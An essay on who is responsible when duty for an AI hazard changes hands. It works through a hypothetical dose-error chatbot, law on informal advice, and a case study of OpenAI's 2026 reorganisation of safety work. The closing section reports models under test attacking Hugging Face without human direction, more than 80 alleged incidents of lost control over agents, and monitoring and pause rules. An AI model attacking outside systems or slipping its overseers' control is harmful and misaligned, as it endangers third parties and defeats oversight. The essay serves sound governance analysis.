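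Resigning ends an employee's contractual duties and most of her contribution to what the company does next. She still knows about the hazard, though, so the arguments from Singer and Goodin still apply. If Ana resigned in protest without telling Ben about the retests, users would be worse off than if she had stayed and designed menus, because he could no longer walk over and ask her. She should hand over what she knows before she leaves. After that, she can no longer see whether Ben is doing anything about the hazard, and her remaining duty is mostly to speak up if she learns something new.

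Leaving can give a warning more force. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, and he had left before any of his shares vested, so nobody could easily accuse him of protecting his wealth. But an exit agreement can suppress a warning. Sayidali and colleagues recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An employee who knows of an unfixed hazard should be very reluctant to sign such a promise, because hers may be the only warning outsiders would get.

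People can also be heard without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, but judged the risk from current models to be low. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains that he was critical of the whole industry. He gave up inside access but will continue related work, with more freedom to publish what he finds.

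In October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*). He concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

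His concession matters most for people who know about a specific hazard. Bengio may well be right about where researchers should spend the coming years, but his argument gives nobody a reason to leave before the handover is finished. If many safety researchers took his advice in the same month, the companies would lose much of what they know about their own models, and each unfinished handover would leave somebody like Ben with a hazard he could not explain.

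## What informal advice commits the adviser to

Ana still works at the company, designing menus, when the engineer messages her to ask whether there is anything to worry about. Suppose he adds that his team will release a new version of the chat model on Friday. Ana has no duty for the dose hazard and no authority over the release, so anything she tells him is informal advice. She might have owed him a warning even if he hadn't asked, but now she also has to decide how to answer.

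### Four replies

| Ana's reply | What the engineer will probably do | What Ana has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| "It should be fine" | Release on Friday without asking anyone else | Vouching for a version she has never tested |
| A full account of the hazard | Ask for a new test before Friday | Whether the account is accurate, and whether she left out anything important |
| "Ask Ben" | Ask Ben, if he can reach him in time | Whether Ben is the right person, and whether she made an urgent question sound routine |
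| Silence | Ask someone else, or assume there is no problem | What she could expect him to read into it |

"It should be fine" is the friendliest reply Ana could give, but also the worst, because she has no good reason to say it, even if it turns out to be true. She has not tested the model for six weeks, and she knows that an earlier update made the errors more frequent.

"Ask Ben" works well if Ben knows about the hazard. If Ana suspects that he doesn't, she is sending the engineer to somebody who may say in good faith that there is no problem. And if Ben is away until Monday, the engineer may release the model without asking him.

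In about two minutes, Ana could write a better message that summarizes the full account and brings in Ben: "Six weeks ago the model gave wrong medicine doses in 3% of long test conversations. I haven't tested it since, so please don't release on my word. Ben owns this now, and I've copied him in. Get a test result for the new version from him first."

### Why an answer carries responsibility

Ana is responsible for her reply because she knows more about the hazard than the engineer does, she can foresee that he will rely on her, and she lets him. If he had run the dose test himself that morning, he would know more than she does. If he were asking out of curiosity and had nothing to do with the release, she could hardly foresee that anything would depend on her answer. If she tells him not to base the release on her answer, she has not let him rely on it for that decision.

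The philosopher Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), distinguishes giving people evidence from giving them your word. If the engineer found Ana's old report in a shared folder, he would have evidence, and would have to judge for himself how far to trust it. If she tells him that the model is fine, she gives him her word and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. A brief reassurance can therefore commit her to more than a detailed report of test results would.

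Ana is responsible for the quality of her advice, and whoever approves the release is responsible for that decision. We should judge her advice by what she knew when she gave it. A careful, dated account was still good advice if the model has got worse since, but writing "it should be fine" was careless even if nobody gets hurt. The engineer may be at fault too, for relying on a chat message when he could have asked for a test. This resembles what Ludwig says about people in epistemic roles, except that nobody has given Ana such a role.

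Eric Wiland argues instead in *Guided by Voices* (2021), roughly, that when someone acts on advice because they trust the adviser, the two act together. On that view, Ana would have a part in the release itself. This seems too strong for one short message to a colleague, but more plausible if he always does what she recommends.

### A reference from a bank

Judges have often had to decide when a remark becomes a commitment. Their cases are only an analogy for Ana's moral position, because they are about who pays damages, and an injured user would normally sue the company rather than Ana.

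The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its debts, so the agency's bank asked the client's bank, which gave a favourable reference. The client went out of business, and the agency lost about £17,000. Its claim against the client's bank failed. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* points out that the agency's bank had asked for the reference on the basis that it would be "without responsibility", and that the client's bank had repeated this in its answer.

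The House of Lords nevertheless took the opportunity to hold that a careless answer can make an adviser liable, even if nobody paid for it. Skrine's *Mind Your Words* summarises the three courses that Lord Reid thought were open to someone who knows that another person is relying on his skill. He can decline to answer, answer while making clear that he accepts no responsibility, or answer without that qualification. Only the last commits him, and Lord Devlin described the resulting responsibility as one "voluntarily accepted or undertaken", in a passage reprinted in *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference*.

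An adviser who says "It should be fine" is answering without qualification, while one who says "ask Ben" is declining to answer. In her longer message, Ana accepts responsibility for what she found six weeks ago, but not for the current version.

A bare disclaimer would help her less. The bank's disclaimer defeated a claim for lost money, but under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 an English business cannot use such a notice to escape liability for negligently causing death or injury. There is also a moral difference, because the engineer can judge how far to trust her if she says "I haven't tested it for six weeks", but learns nothing about the model from "I take no responsibility for this".

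### Unpaid help between friends

In 2013 Basia Lejonvarn, an architect, helped her friends the Burgesses landscape their garden in London. A garden designer had quoted them about £156,000, plus planting, which they thought was too expensive. Lejonvarn found a cheaper builder and managed the early work without charge, hoping to be paid for design work later. Within weeks of the builder starting, the friends fell out over the cost and quality of the work. The Burgesses sued her for about £265,000.

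In *Lejonvarn v Burgess* (2017), the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that Lejonvarn had no contract with the Burgesses but owed them a duty of care. Lord Justice Hamblen, who gave the judgment, relied on the fact that she had offered professional skills, had described her role in an email, and knew the Burgesses were depending on her. He also noted that this was a significant project over a fairly long period and "not a case of brief ad hoc advice". But he stressed that she had no duty to provide any services, only to take reasonable care over those she did provide.

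The same judgment quotes Lord Hoffmann's account, from an earlier case, of how far an adviser's responsibility extends. A court asks whether the adviser took responsibility for the accuracy of the information to this particular person and for this particular use. It bases its answer on what others could reasonably infer from her conduct, regardless of what she intended. Ana therefore couldn't defend "it should be fine" by explaining that she was only being friendly. But if she had answered a colleague's question about menu wording, and a manager had then pasted her answer into a release approval, she would not have vouched for the release.

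At the trial in 2018 the Burgesses lost all their claims. An article by Sheard (2019), one of Lejonvarn's barristers, explains why. The Burgesses argued that because Lejonvarn sometimes inspected the site, she was negligent when she stayed away. The judge held that she could have been negligent if she had inspected a wall and missed a fault that any competent architect would have noticed, but not for an inspection she never made. Fenwick Elliott's *Burgess & Anor v Lejonvarn (UK) Ltd* quotes the judge's summary that an unpaid professional is liable for what she does and not for what she fails to do.

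On this view, answering one question does not oblige Ana to answer the next or to retest the model. But if she tells the engineer that she tried the new version this morning and it looked fine, she needs to have tried it properly.

### Starting to help, and stopping

American courts have a more explicit rule for help that is meant to protect third parties, such as users. The Illinois Supreme Court's judgment by Karmeier (2011), in *Bell v. Hutsell*, sets out the two relevant sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the summary that covers warnings after a sale. Section 323 is about someone who undertakes to protect the person she is helping. Section 324A is about someone who provides a service to one person that she should recognise as necessary to protect another. If she is careless and the other person suffers physical harm, she may be liable if

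- her carelessness increased the risk,
- she had undertaken to perform a duty that the person she was helping owed to the victim, or
- the harm happened because somebody relied on her.

Ana's "it should be fine" could meet the first or third condition if it led the engineer to skip a test. The second would fit if Ben asked her to keep watching for wrong doses while he was busy and she agreed. Section 311 fits her case more closely. It makes a person who carelessly gives false information liable if someone reasonably acts on it and this injures people the person should have expected to be put in danger.

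In *Bell*, two parents allegedly told their son that they would not tolerate drinking at his party and would monitor it. According to the victim's mother, they saw teenagers drinking and did nothing. An 18-year-old guest drove into a tree and died. The court held that the parents had not undertaken to protect the guest, because they had only told their son what they intended and never acted on it. A broken promise generally creates liability only if someone relied on it. So if Ana tells her new manager that she plans to look into the doses and then forgets, she has not let the engineer down. But if she tells the engineer "I'll check before Friday", he may stop looking for anyone else to do it. She should then either check or tell him in time that she won't.

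People who start to help may normally stop, unless that would leave the other person worse off than before. Karmeier contrasts *Bell* with *Wakulich v. Mraz*, in which two brothers allegedly put an unconscious 16-year-old in a room, checked on her occasionally and stopped others from calling for medical help. She died the next day. The court let the claim proceed because the brothers had taken complete charge of her care. Ana would do something similar on a small scale if she told the engineer not to bother Ben.

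These rules also limit the adviser's duty to risks the adviser could foresee. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), the California Supreme Court considered research on silicone's toxicity that Dow Chemical had done for its subsidiary Dow Corning, which made medical devices, among other products. The court held that Dow Chemical owed the people suing it no duty under section 324A because it could not have foreseen the risk to them when it did the research. Ana can't claim that the risk was unforeseeable if the engineer has told her what he plans to release and when.

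### What doctors tell one another

Doctors often ask colleagues for quick opinions on patients those colleagues have never seen, so the medical profession has had to think about informal advice more than most. In August 2014 Sherry Simon, a nurse practitioner at a Minnesota clinic, saw Susan Warren, who had abdominal pain, fever and chills. Tests showed an unusually high white blood cell count. Simon thought Warren had an infection and should be in hospital, so she phoned the local hospital and spoke for about ten minutes to Richard Dinter, one of the doctors who decided on admissions. By her account, he said diabetes was the likely cause and Warren did not need to be admitted. Dinter remembers the conversation differently. Warren died three days later of sepsis from an untreated infection.

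Two lower courts held that Dinter owed Warren no duty because she was never his patient. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed them in *Warren v. Dinter*. Lillehaug (2019), writing for the majority, held that a doctor acting professionally owes a duty to someone if he can reasonably foresee that she will rely on what he does and suffer harm if he is careless. The majority left it to a trial to decide whether Dinter had been careless. Two justices dissented, pointing out that Dinter had not seen the records, that Simon asked a second doctor afterwards, and that Simon could still have sent Warren to the emergency department.

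The majority also said that it was not ruling on informal advice. Simon had followed the hospital's procedure for admitting patients, in which Dinter was the gatekeeper, rather than casually asking a colleague's opinion. In Carla's company the gatekeeper is Ben, if he has the power to delay a release. Ana can only influence the decision. If the engineer asks Ben in the corridor and he says "go ahead", he has made a decision, however casually.

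An adviser without the authority to approve a decision can still be liable. Lillehaug recalls *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), in which Joan Togstad asked a lawyer whether she could sue over her husband's medical treatment. The lawyer took notes and said he did not think she had a case. She believed him, and by the time she looked into it again, the deadline for suing had passed. The court held that he owed her a duty of care, although he had never expressly taken her on as a client. An adviser's "It should be fine" could do the same damage, because an expert's reassurance gives people a reason to stop asking.

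Minnesota is in a minority. *Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine* (2022) reviewed court opinions from all 50 states and found that most courts recognise no duty without a doctor–patient relationship. It gives the example of a general paediatrician who tells a neurologist everything relevant about a child. The neurologist overlooks a danger that any competent neurologist would have seen but a paediatrician would not. The paediatrician reasonably follows the advice, and the child is harmed. Under the majority rule, the family may have no claim against either doctor, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody was morally at fault. That conclusion would be equally odd if a product engineer had trusted Ana's careless answer on something only she understood.

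### Advice in place of a handover

Suppose Ben would need eight hours to learn the dose test, while Ana can answer a question about it in ten minutes. Everyone will sensibly ask Ana. After 48 questions, the company has spent eight hours on her answers, and Ben still can't run the test. Even if every answer was correct, together they have hidden the fact that the handover never happened, and Carla may not find out until Ana goes on holiday.

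If Ben also follows Ana's advice on every release, she is in effect making the decisions. British company law covers a similar situation on boards. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as someone whose directions or instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. A shadow director owes the company a director's duties, so far as they can apply. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, the Court of Appeal held that advice can count as direction, and that the board need not have surrendered its own judgement. The Act makes an exception for professional advice, so a solicitor does not become a shadow director just because the board usually acts on his legal advice.

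One message to an engineer would never make Ana responsible for releases. But if Ben had habitually approved whatever she recommended for months, it would be fair to hold her responsible for the releases as well as for the advice. Ben would be responsible too, because he accepted the job. Ana can avoid becoming responsible for releases by showing Ben how to run the test when the third question arrives. If she wants to stop answering altogether, she should first tell the people who rely on her whom to ask instead.

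### Silence read as approval

The engineer might instead post in a channel with thirty people: "Ana worked on this, so unless she objects I'll assume we're good for Friday."

He can't oblige Ana to reply just by announcing how he will interpret silence. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse for £30 15s and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew did not reply, and the court held that there was no sale. Ana may be on a plane, or may have muted the channel months ago.

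But the rule about the horse protects a silent person from a bargain she never agreed to, whereas in the engineer's case the users bear the risk. If Ana has read the post, knows the engineer will take her silence as a yes, and could object in one sentence, she is letting him rely on her as much as if she had said yes.

How much Ana's silence means also depends on how safe it is for her to speak. Pettit argued in *Enfranchising Silence* (1994) that silence can express approval only where people are free to object. If Carla has made clear that she doesn't want to hear from the old safety team, an engineer who knows this has little reason to think that Ana approves. He would do better to require explicit approval from Ben and treat anything else as a refusal.

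### Whether advisers will stop talking

If colleagues may blame Ana for a bad answer, she has a reason to give none, and the company loses the advice of the person who knows most about the hazard. Miller (2020), in *Torts*, argued that the standard in *Warren* was so broad that it could end informal consultations, and medical associations had given the court a similar warning. Lejonvarn's experience gives even careful advisers something to fear. She won, but only after spending years defending herself over a favour. She put her legal costs at £724,265, according to Estates Gazette, though English courts normally order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs.

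There is little evidence on how often this fear keeps people quiet. *Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine* found no studies comparing doctors' willingness to advise in states with different rules. It also cites a review in which greater liability was not associated with better care, so the threat of a lawsuit may not improve advice much either.

Some of the advice that would disappear is not worth having. *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) compared informal opinions with formal consultations on the same hospital patients. According to the summary in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *The Dangers of Curbside Consults… and Why We Need Them*, the informal adviser had received incomplete or inaccurate information in about half of 47 cases, and the formal consultation led to different advice in 60% of cases. Ana would likewise give a worse answer if an engineer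 forgot to tell her that the new version also answers questions about children's medicines.

How much people lose without informal advice depends on what else is available. A rural doctor may only be able to reach a specialist by phone, so a hurried opinion may be better than none. The engineer can ask Ben, and there is a test that takes an afternoon. He doesn't need Ana's reassurance, but he does need to know, as she does, that updates can make the errors worse. It makes sense to hold her to a standard that discourages her from reassuring him and is easy to meet when she tells him what she knows.

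*Curbside Consults* proposes a standard of this kind for doctors. They should ask for the facts they need, keep to subjects they know, state the limits of their opinion, and decline if they can't give a useful one. Doctors have not yet agreed on good practice. Gwiazdon and Stead note in *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice* (2026) that doctors usually pick up how to handle these conversations informally, often by watching colleagues.

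Carla could also require her staff to put any advice about a hazard in the record where the company tracks it, and to copy in the hazard's owner. A written record protects a careful adviser, because if a manager later claims that Ana approved the release, Ana can produce the message in which she declined to. Copying in Ben lets him correct anything out of date and see what people are asking.

Carla could also promise not to punish anyone for a careful answer that turns out to be wrong. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument in *Leviathan* (1651), that someone who asks for advice cannot fairly punish the adviser for it, because asking permits the adviser to say what he thinks best. That is a good rule between the engineer and Ana, but it does not bind a user who took a wrong dose, since the user never asked Ana for anything. It also does not protect an adviser who said something she had no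 reason to believe.

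## The reassignment of catastrophic-risk work at OpenAI in 2026

We can decide what Ana, Ben and Carla knew, but outsiders studying OpenAI's reorganisation of its catastrophic-risk work have only news reports, a denial and the company's published documents.

### What changed, and what OpenAI disputes

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and moved responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied the breakup in a statement to ETV Bharat, in which a spokesperson listed research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, and named Saachi Jain as head of safety.

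TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes that the work was divided among senior staff. The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team, and the spokesperson did not explain who is in it or what it does.

Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to run the team, stayed at OpenAI. He now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (2026). Self-improvement is also one of the three areas the spokesperson listed, so he may have kept part of his old duty, but the spokesperson did not name that area's leader in the statement.

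OpenAI had reorganised its safety staff several times before. In 2024 it dissolved Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, and AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness in 2025. Early in 2026 the company disbanded Mission Alignment, a team that promoted the company's stated mission, and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". Achiam had left by August, as had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes Heidecke's exit as one of a series of departures from the safety and alignment teams.

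By the time of the reported change, OpenAI knew of at least one serious hazard. Models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

The attack happened before the reassignment, so the reassignment can't have caused it or changed who is to blame for it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the attack in November. His office called it "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the defendants as the company and the OpenAI Foundation, so the case may never determine which individuals were at fault. An OpenAI spokesperson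 replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Who assesses, who decides and who oversees

The first version of OpenAI's safety policy, from December 2023, gave the Preparedness team the duty to run evaluations and "synthesize reports" to inform the company's decisions. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, quotes the passage in which OpenAI promised this. The policy also created a Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company.

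The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was in use when the team reportedly closed. It attributes the tests only to "our team" and describes the other roles in more detail.

| Role | Who holds it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's capabilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | It can only recommend; the chief executive or a deputy appoints its members for one-year terms |
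| Decide whether to release the model | The chief executive, or someone he designates | He may decide without the group |
| Oversee | The board's Safety and Security Committee | It can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision |

OpenAI could therefore close the Preparedness team without breaking the framework or changing a word of it.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with the California law and an Irish subsidiary for the EU code. The "Head of Preparedness" appears only in a list of people who may propose changes to the document. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish material changes, but removing one entry from that list might not count as material.

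Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes version 2.2, from 2025, among twelve companies' policies. That version creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who must ensure that the company follows the policy and must approve the training and release decisions it covers. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The 2025 arrangement would protect a duty better in a reorganisation, because one person would still hold the post even if the company dissolved any of its teams. It wouldn't guarantee that this person had the time or independence to do the job well.

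### Is there a named owner?

Jain is the only owner OpenAI has publicly named. TNW noted in August that the company had not identified the senior staff under her. OpenAI may well have a complete internal list, which matters more than a public one because an employee who finds a hazard has to know whom to tell.

The Hugging Face attack shows why such a list needs care. The spokesperson's three areas are the ones that the Preparedness Framework tracks most closely. The governance framework has a different list, which includes harmful manipulation and "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The attack took cyber skill, but no human had directed the models to carry it out, so the cybersecurity leader and somebody working on loss of control could each reasonably treat it as the other's problem. Ana's dose hazard could fall between two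 product teams in the same way.

Somebody at OpenAI is probably responsible for loss-of-control risk, since the company employs many people to study it, but the public statement doesn't show who.

In August, OpenAI announced a rule that is clearer about what must happen than about who must do it. The company's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

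Alerting three teams at once could lead each to leave the problem to the others, but the deadline makes this less likely because the default after half an hour is to stop the run. Giving one person on duty the power to pause the run would be safer still, if people behave at all like the AI teams that did better with one safety lead.

### Have the new owners accepted?

There is no public record of what the area leaders agreed to do. This may not matter for some of them, because on Ludwig's account an employee accepts a job's duties when he takes the job. A scientist who already led research on biological risks would not have to promise anything new, but a manager whose job had been to make models more capable would be taking on a different kind of duty and should have agreed to it.

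The evidence about Jain is better. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that she publicly explained in September why OpenAI was holding back a model. After that, she could hardly claim that she wasn't responsible for the safety of new models.

### Do they have the authority?

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence and the chief executive or his deputy decided whether to release a model. The Preparedness team had no formal power to stop a release, so the reorganisation did not take that power away. TNW writes that under the old structure a named team "owned that call" when a model reached a critical threshold, but the framework doesn't support this.

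The team may still have lost influence. Whoever writes the report on a model chooses which tests to run, how to describe a doubtful result and how strongly to object. A dedicated team with its own leader can make these choices more freely than one specialist whose manager wants the model finished. The same would be true of Ana and Ben even if neither could have delayed a release.

The 30-minute rule gives staff some authority, but only over activities inside the company. It isn't publicly known whether an area leader can delay a release or only advise against it, what happens when an area leader and Jain disagree, or how often the chief executive has overruled the advisory group.

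### Did the knowledge move with the duty?

News reports differ on who took over the catastrophic-risk work. TNW reported that OpenAI gave it to senior staff within existing teams, while ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI moved senior employees to those teams to continue it. The difference matters because specialists who moved from the Preparedness team would have brought most of their knowledge with them, while people already in the other teams would have needed a handover, and there is no public description of one.

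The framework makes it less likely that some information will be lost. Before a release, OpenAI must compile one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. It must also document the advisory group's decisions and the reasons for them. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results. A new owner could learn a good deal from these files, but they are less likely to include a test that somebody ran on her own initiative, like Ana's retests, or a suspicion that was left out of the reports.

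Scandinaro is still at the company, so his successors can ask him questions, but it is harder for them to ask Heidecke or Candela's other former colleagues who have left. The head of Preparedness had also changed before. If each of 20 items has a 95% chance of being passed on at a handover, as in the earlier example, the chance that all of them are passed on through two handovers is 0.36², or about 13%.

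The timing was also bad. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about four weeks after the reported change. If the Financial Times is right, the company moved its risk specialists while colleagues were still working out what had happened, when it is most useful to be able to ask the right person.

But some of the gaps in OpenAI's knowledge predated the reorganisation. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. The Preparedness team still existed then, so keeping the team would not by itself have closed these gaps.

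### Is anyone still checking?

OpenAI formally has several layers of oversight. The board's committee can ask for reports, and the directors of the Irish subsidiary oversee the risks that the EU code covers. A binding 2025 agreement with California also requires an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

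None of this shows whether anybody reviewed the reorganisation itself. A British nuclear operator would have had to write an assessment before making a comparable change and send that assessment to the regulator. OpenAI had no such obligation, and there is no public evidence that the board's committee examined the plan in advance or has since checked how it is working.

Outsiders now have some access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.)

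In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It is not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

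The evaluators are also there to study models and safeguards. They may find that a safeguard doesn't work, but they have no particular reason to ask whether the person in charge of it knows it is their responsibility.

### One central team or several embedded ones

The argument for spreading safety specialists among other teams is that they work beside the engineers who can fix problems. TNW points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. Its members may also know the models less well than the people who build them. In the dose case, Ben could change the model himself, while Ana had to send a request and wait.

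The argument against dividing the work among specialists is that nobody may see the overall risk. Suppose the cyber specialists find that a model is good at breaking into systems, and the alignment researchers find that it sometimes ignores instructions. Either result might be tolerable alone, but the combination is close to what happened to Hugging Face. Embedded specialists may also hesitate to delay their own team's product.

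OpenAI's arrangement mixes the two. The advisory group has members from across the company, and its job is to assess overall risk. But it works from reports and its members change, so it depends on specialists to notice a danger and write it down. Jain is better placed to combine the findings if every area leader reports to her and she can order further tests.

Jain's independence matters too, and the EU code provides for it through separate monitoring. TNW reports that OpenAI moved its safety work back into research in July. If Jain answers to someone whose main job is to produce better models, she may find it harder to object to a model. Her reporting line above that level isn't clear from the public record.

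The case for combining the two designs seems stronger than the case for either alone. Each team would have its own specialists, and one person over them would have the authority to stop work and nothing to gain from a release. OpenAI's description of its structure fits this arrangement, but it would also fit one in which four busy managers coordinate only through a weekly meeting.

### What the later decisions show

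On 7 August, about a week after the team reportedly closed, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the July attack. "Critical" is the higher of the framework's two danger levels. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions tests from "the past few days", so someone was still running them, but it attributes the conclusion only to "us".

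On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may have required much of this. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It continued some training and testing of Astra in environments that met its new security requirements. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on what safeguards OpenAI had specified by then and who judged them adequate. An older critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the document rarely states how confident the company must be that its safeguards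 work.

In September OpenAI shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain said had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is stronger evidence that the new arrangement can work, because a named person explained the decision and the company gave up a release. That month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Someone also has to check whether such documents are right, as the Nimrod's safety case showed.

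GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. We can't tell from the release date alone whether OpenAI fixed the problems that held back its predecessor or accepted more risk.

It is tempting to conclude from two cautious decisions that nothing was lost in July. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the attack, and even a weakened safety organisation might have held back a model in those months. Suppose that a sound arrangement would have made each of these decisions with a probability of 90%, and a weak one with a probability of 60%. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance that the arrangement is sound at

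0.9² / (0.9² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.69.

The numbers are invented, and the formula treats the two decisions as independent, which they probably weren't. Still, they show that such evidence should move us from an even chance to roughly two in three.

Both decisions also concern dangers that somebody noticed. People usually fear that after a team is split, neither new team will take responsibility for a hazard, and a hazard like that produces no announcement. Bonta's complaint suggests how many incidents can go undisclosed. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, when it had publicly disclosed 27.

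Internal records would be far more informative than announcements, because they could show who ran the August tests, who first argued for a pause and whether anyone had raised the same concern in June. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and if the case goes to trial, some of those records may become public.
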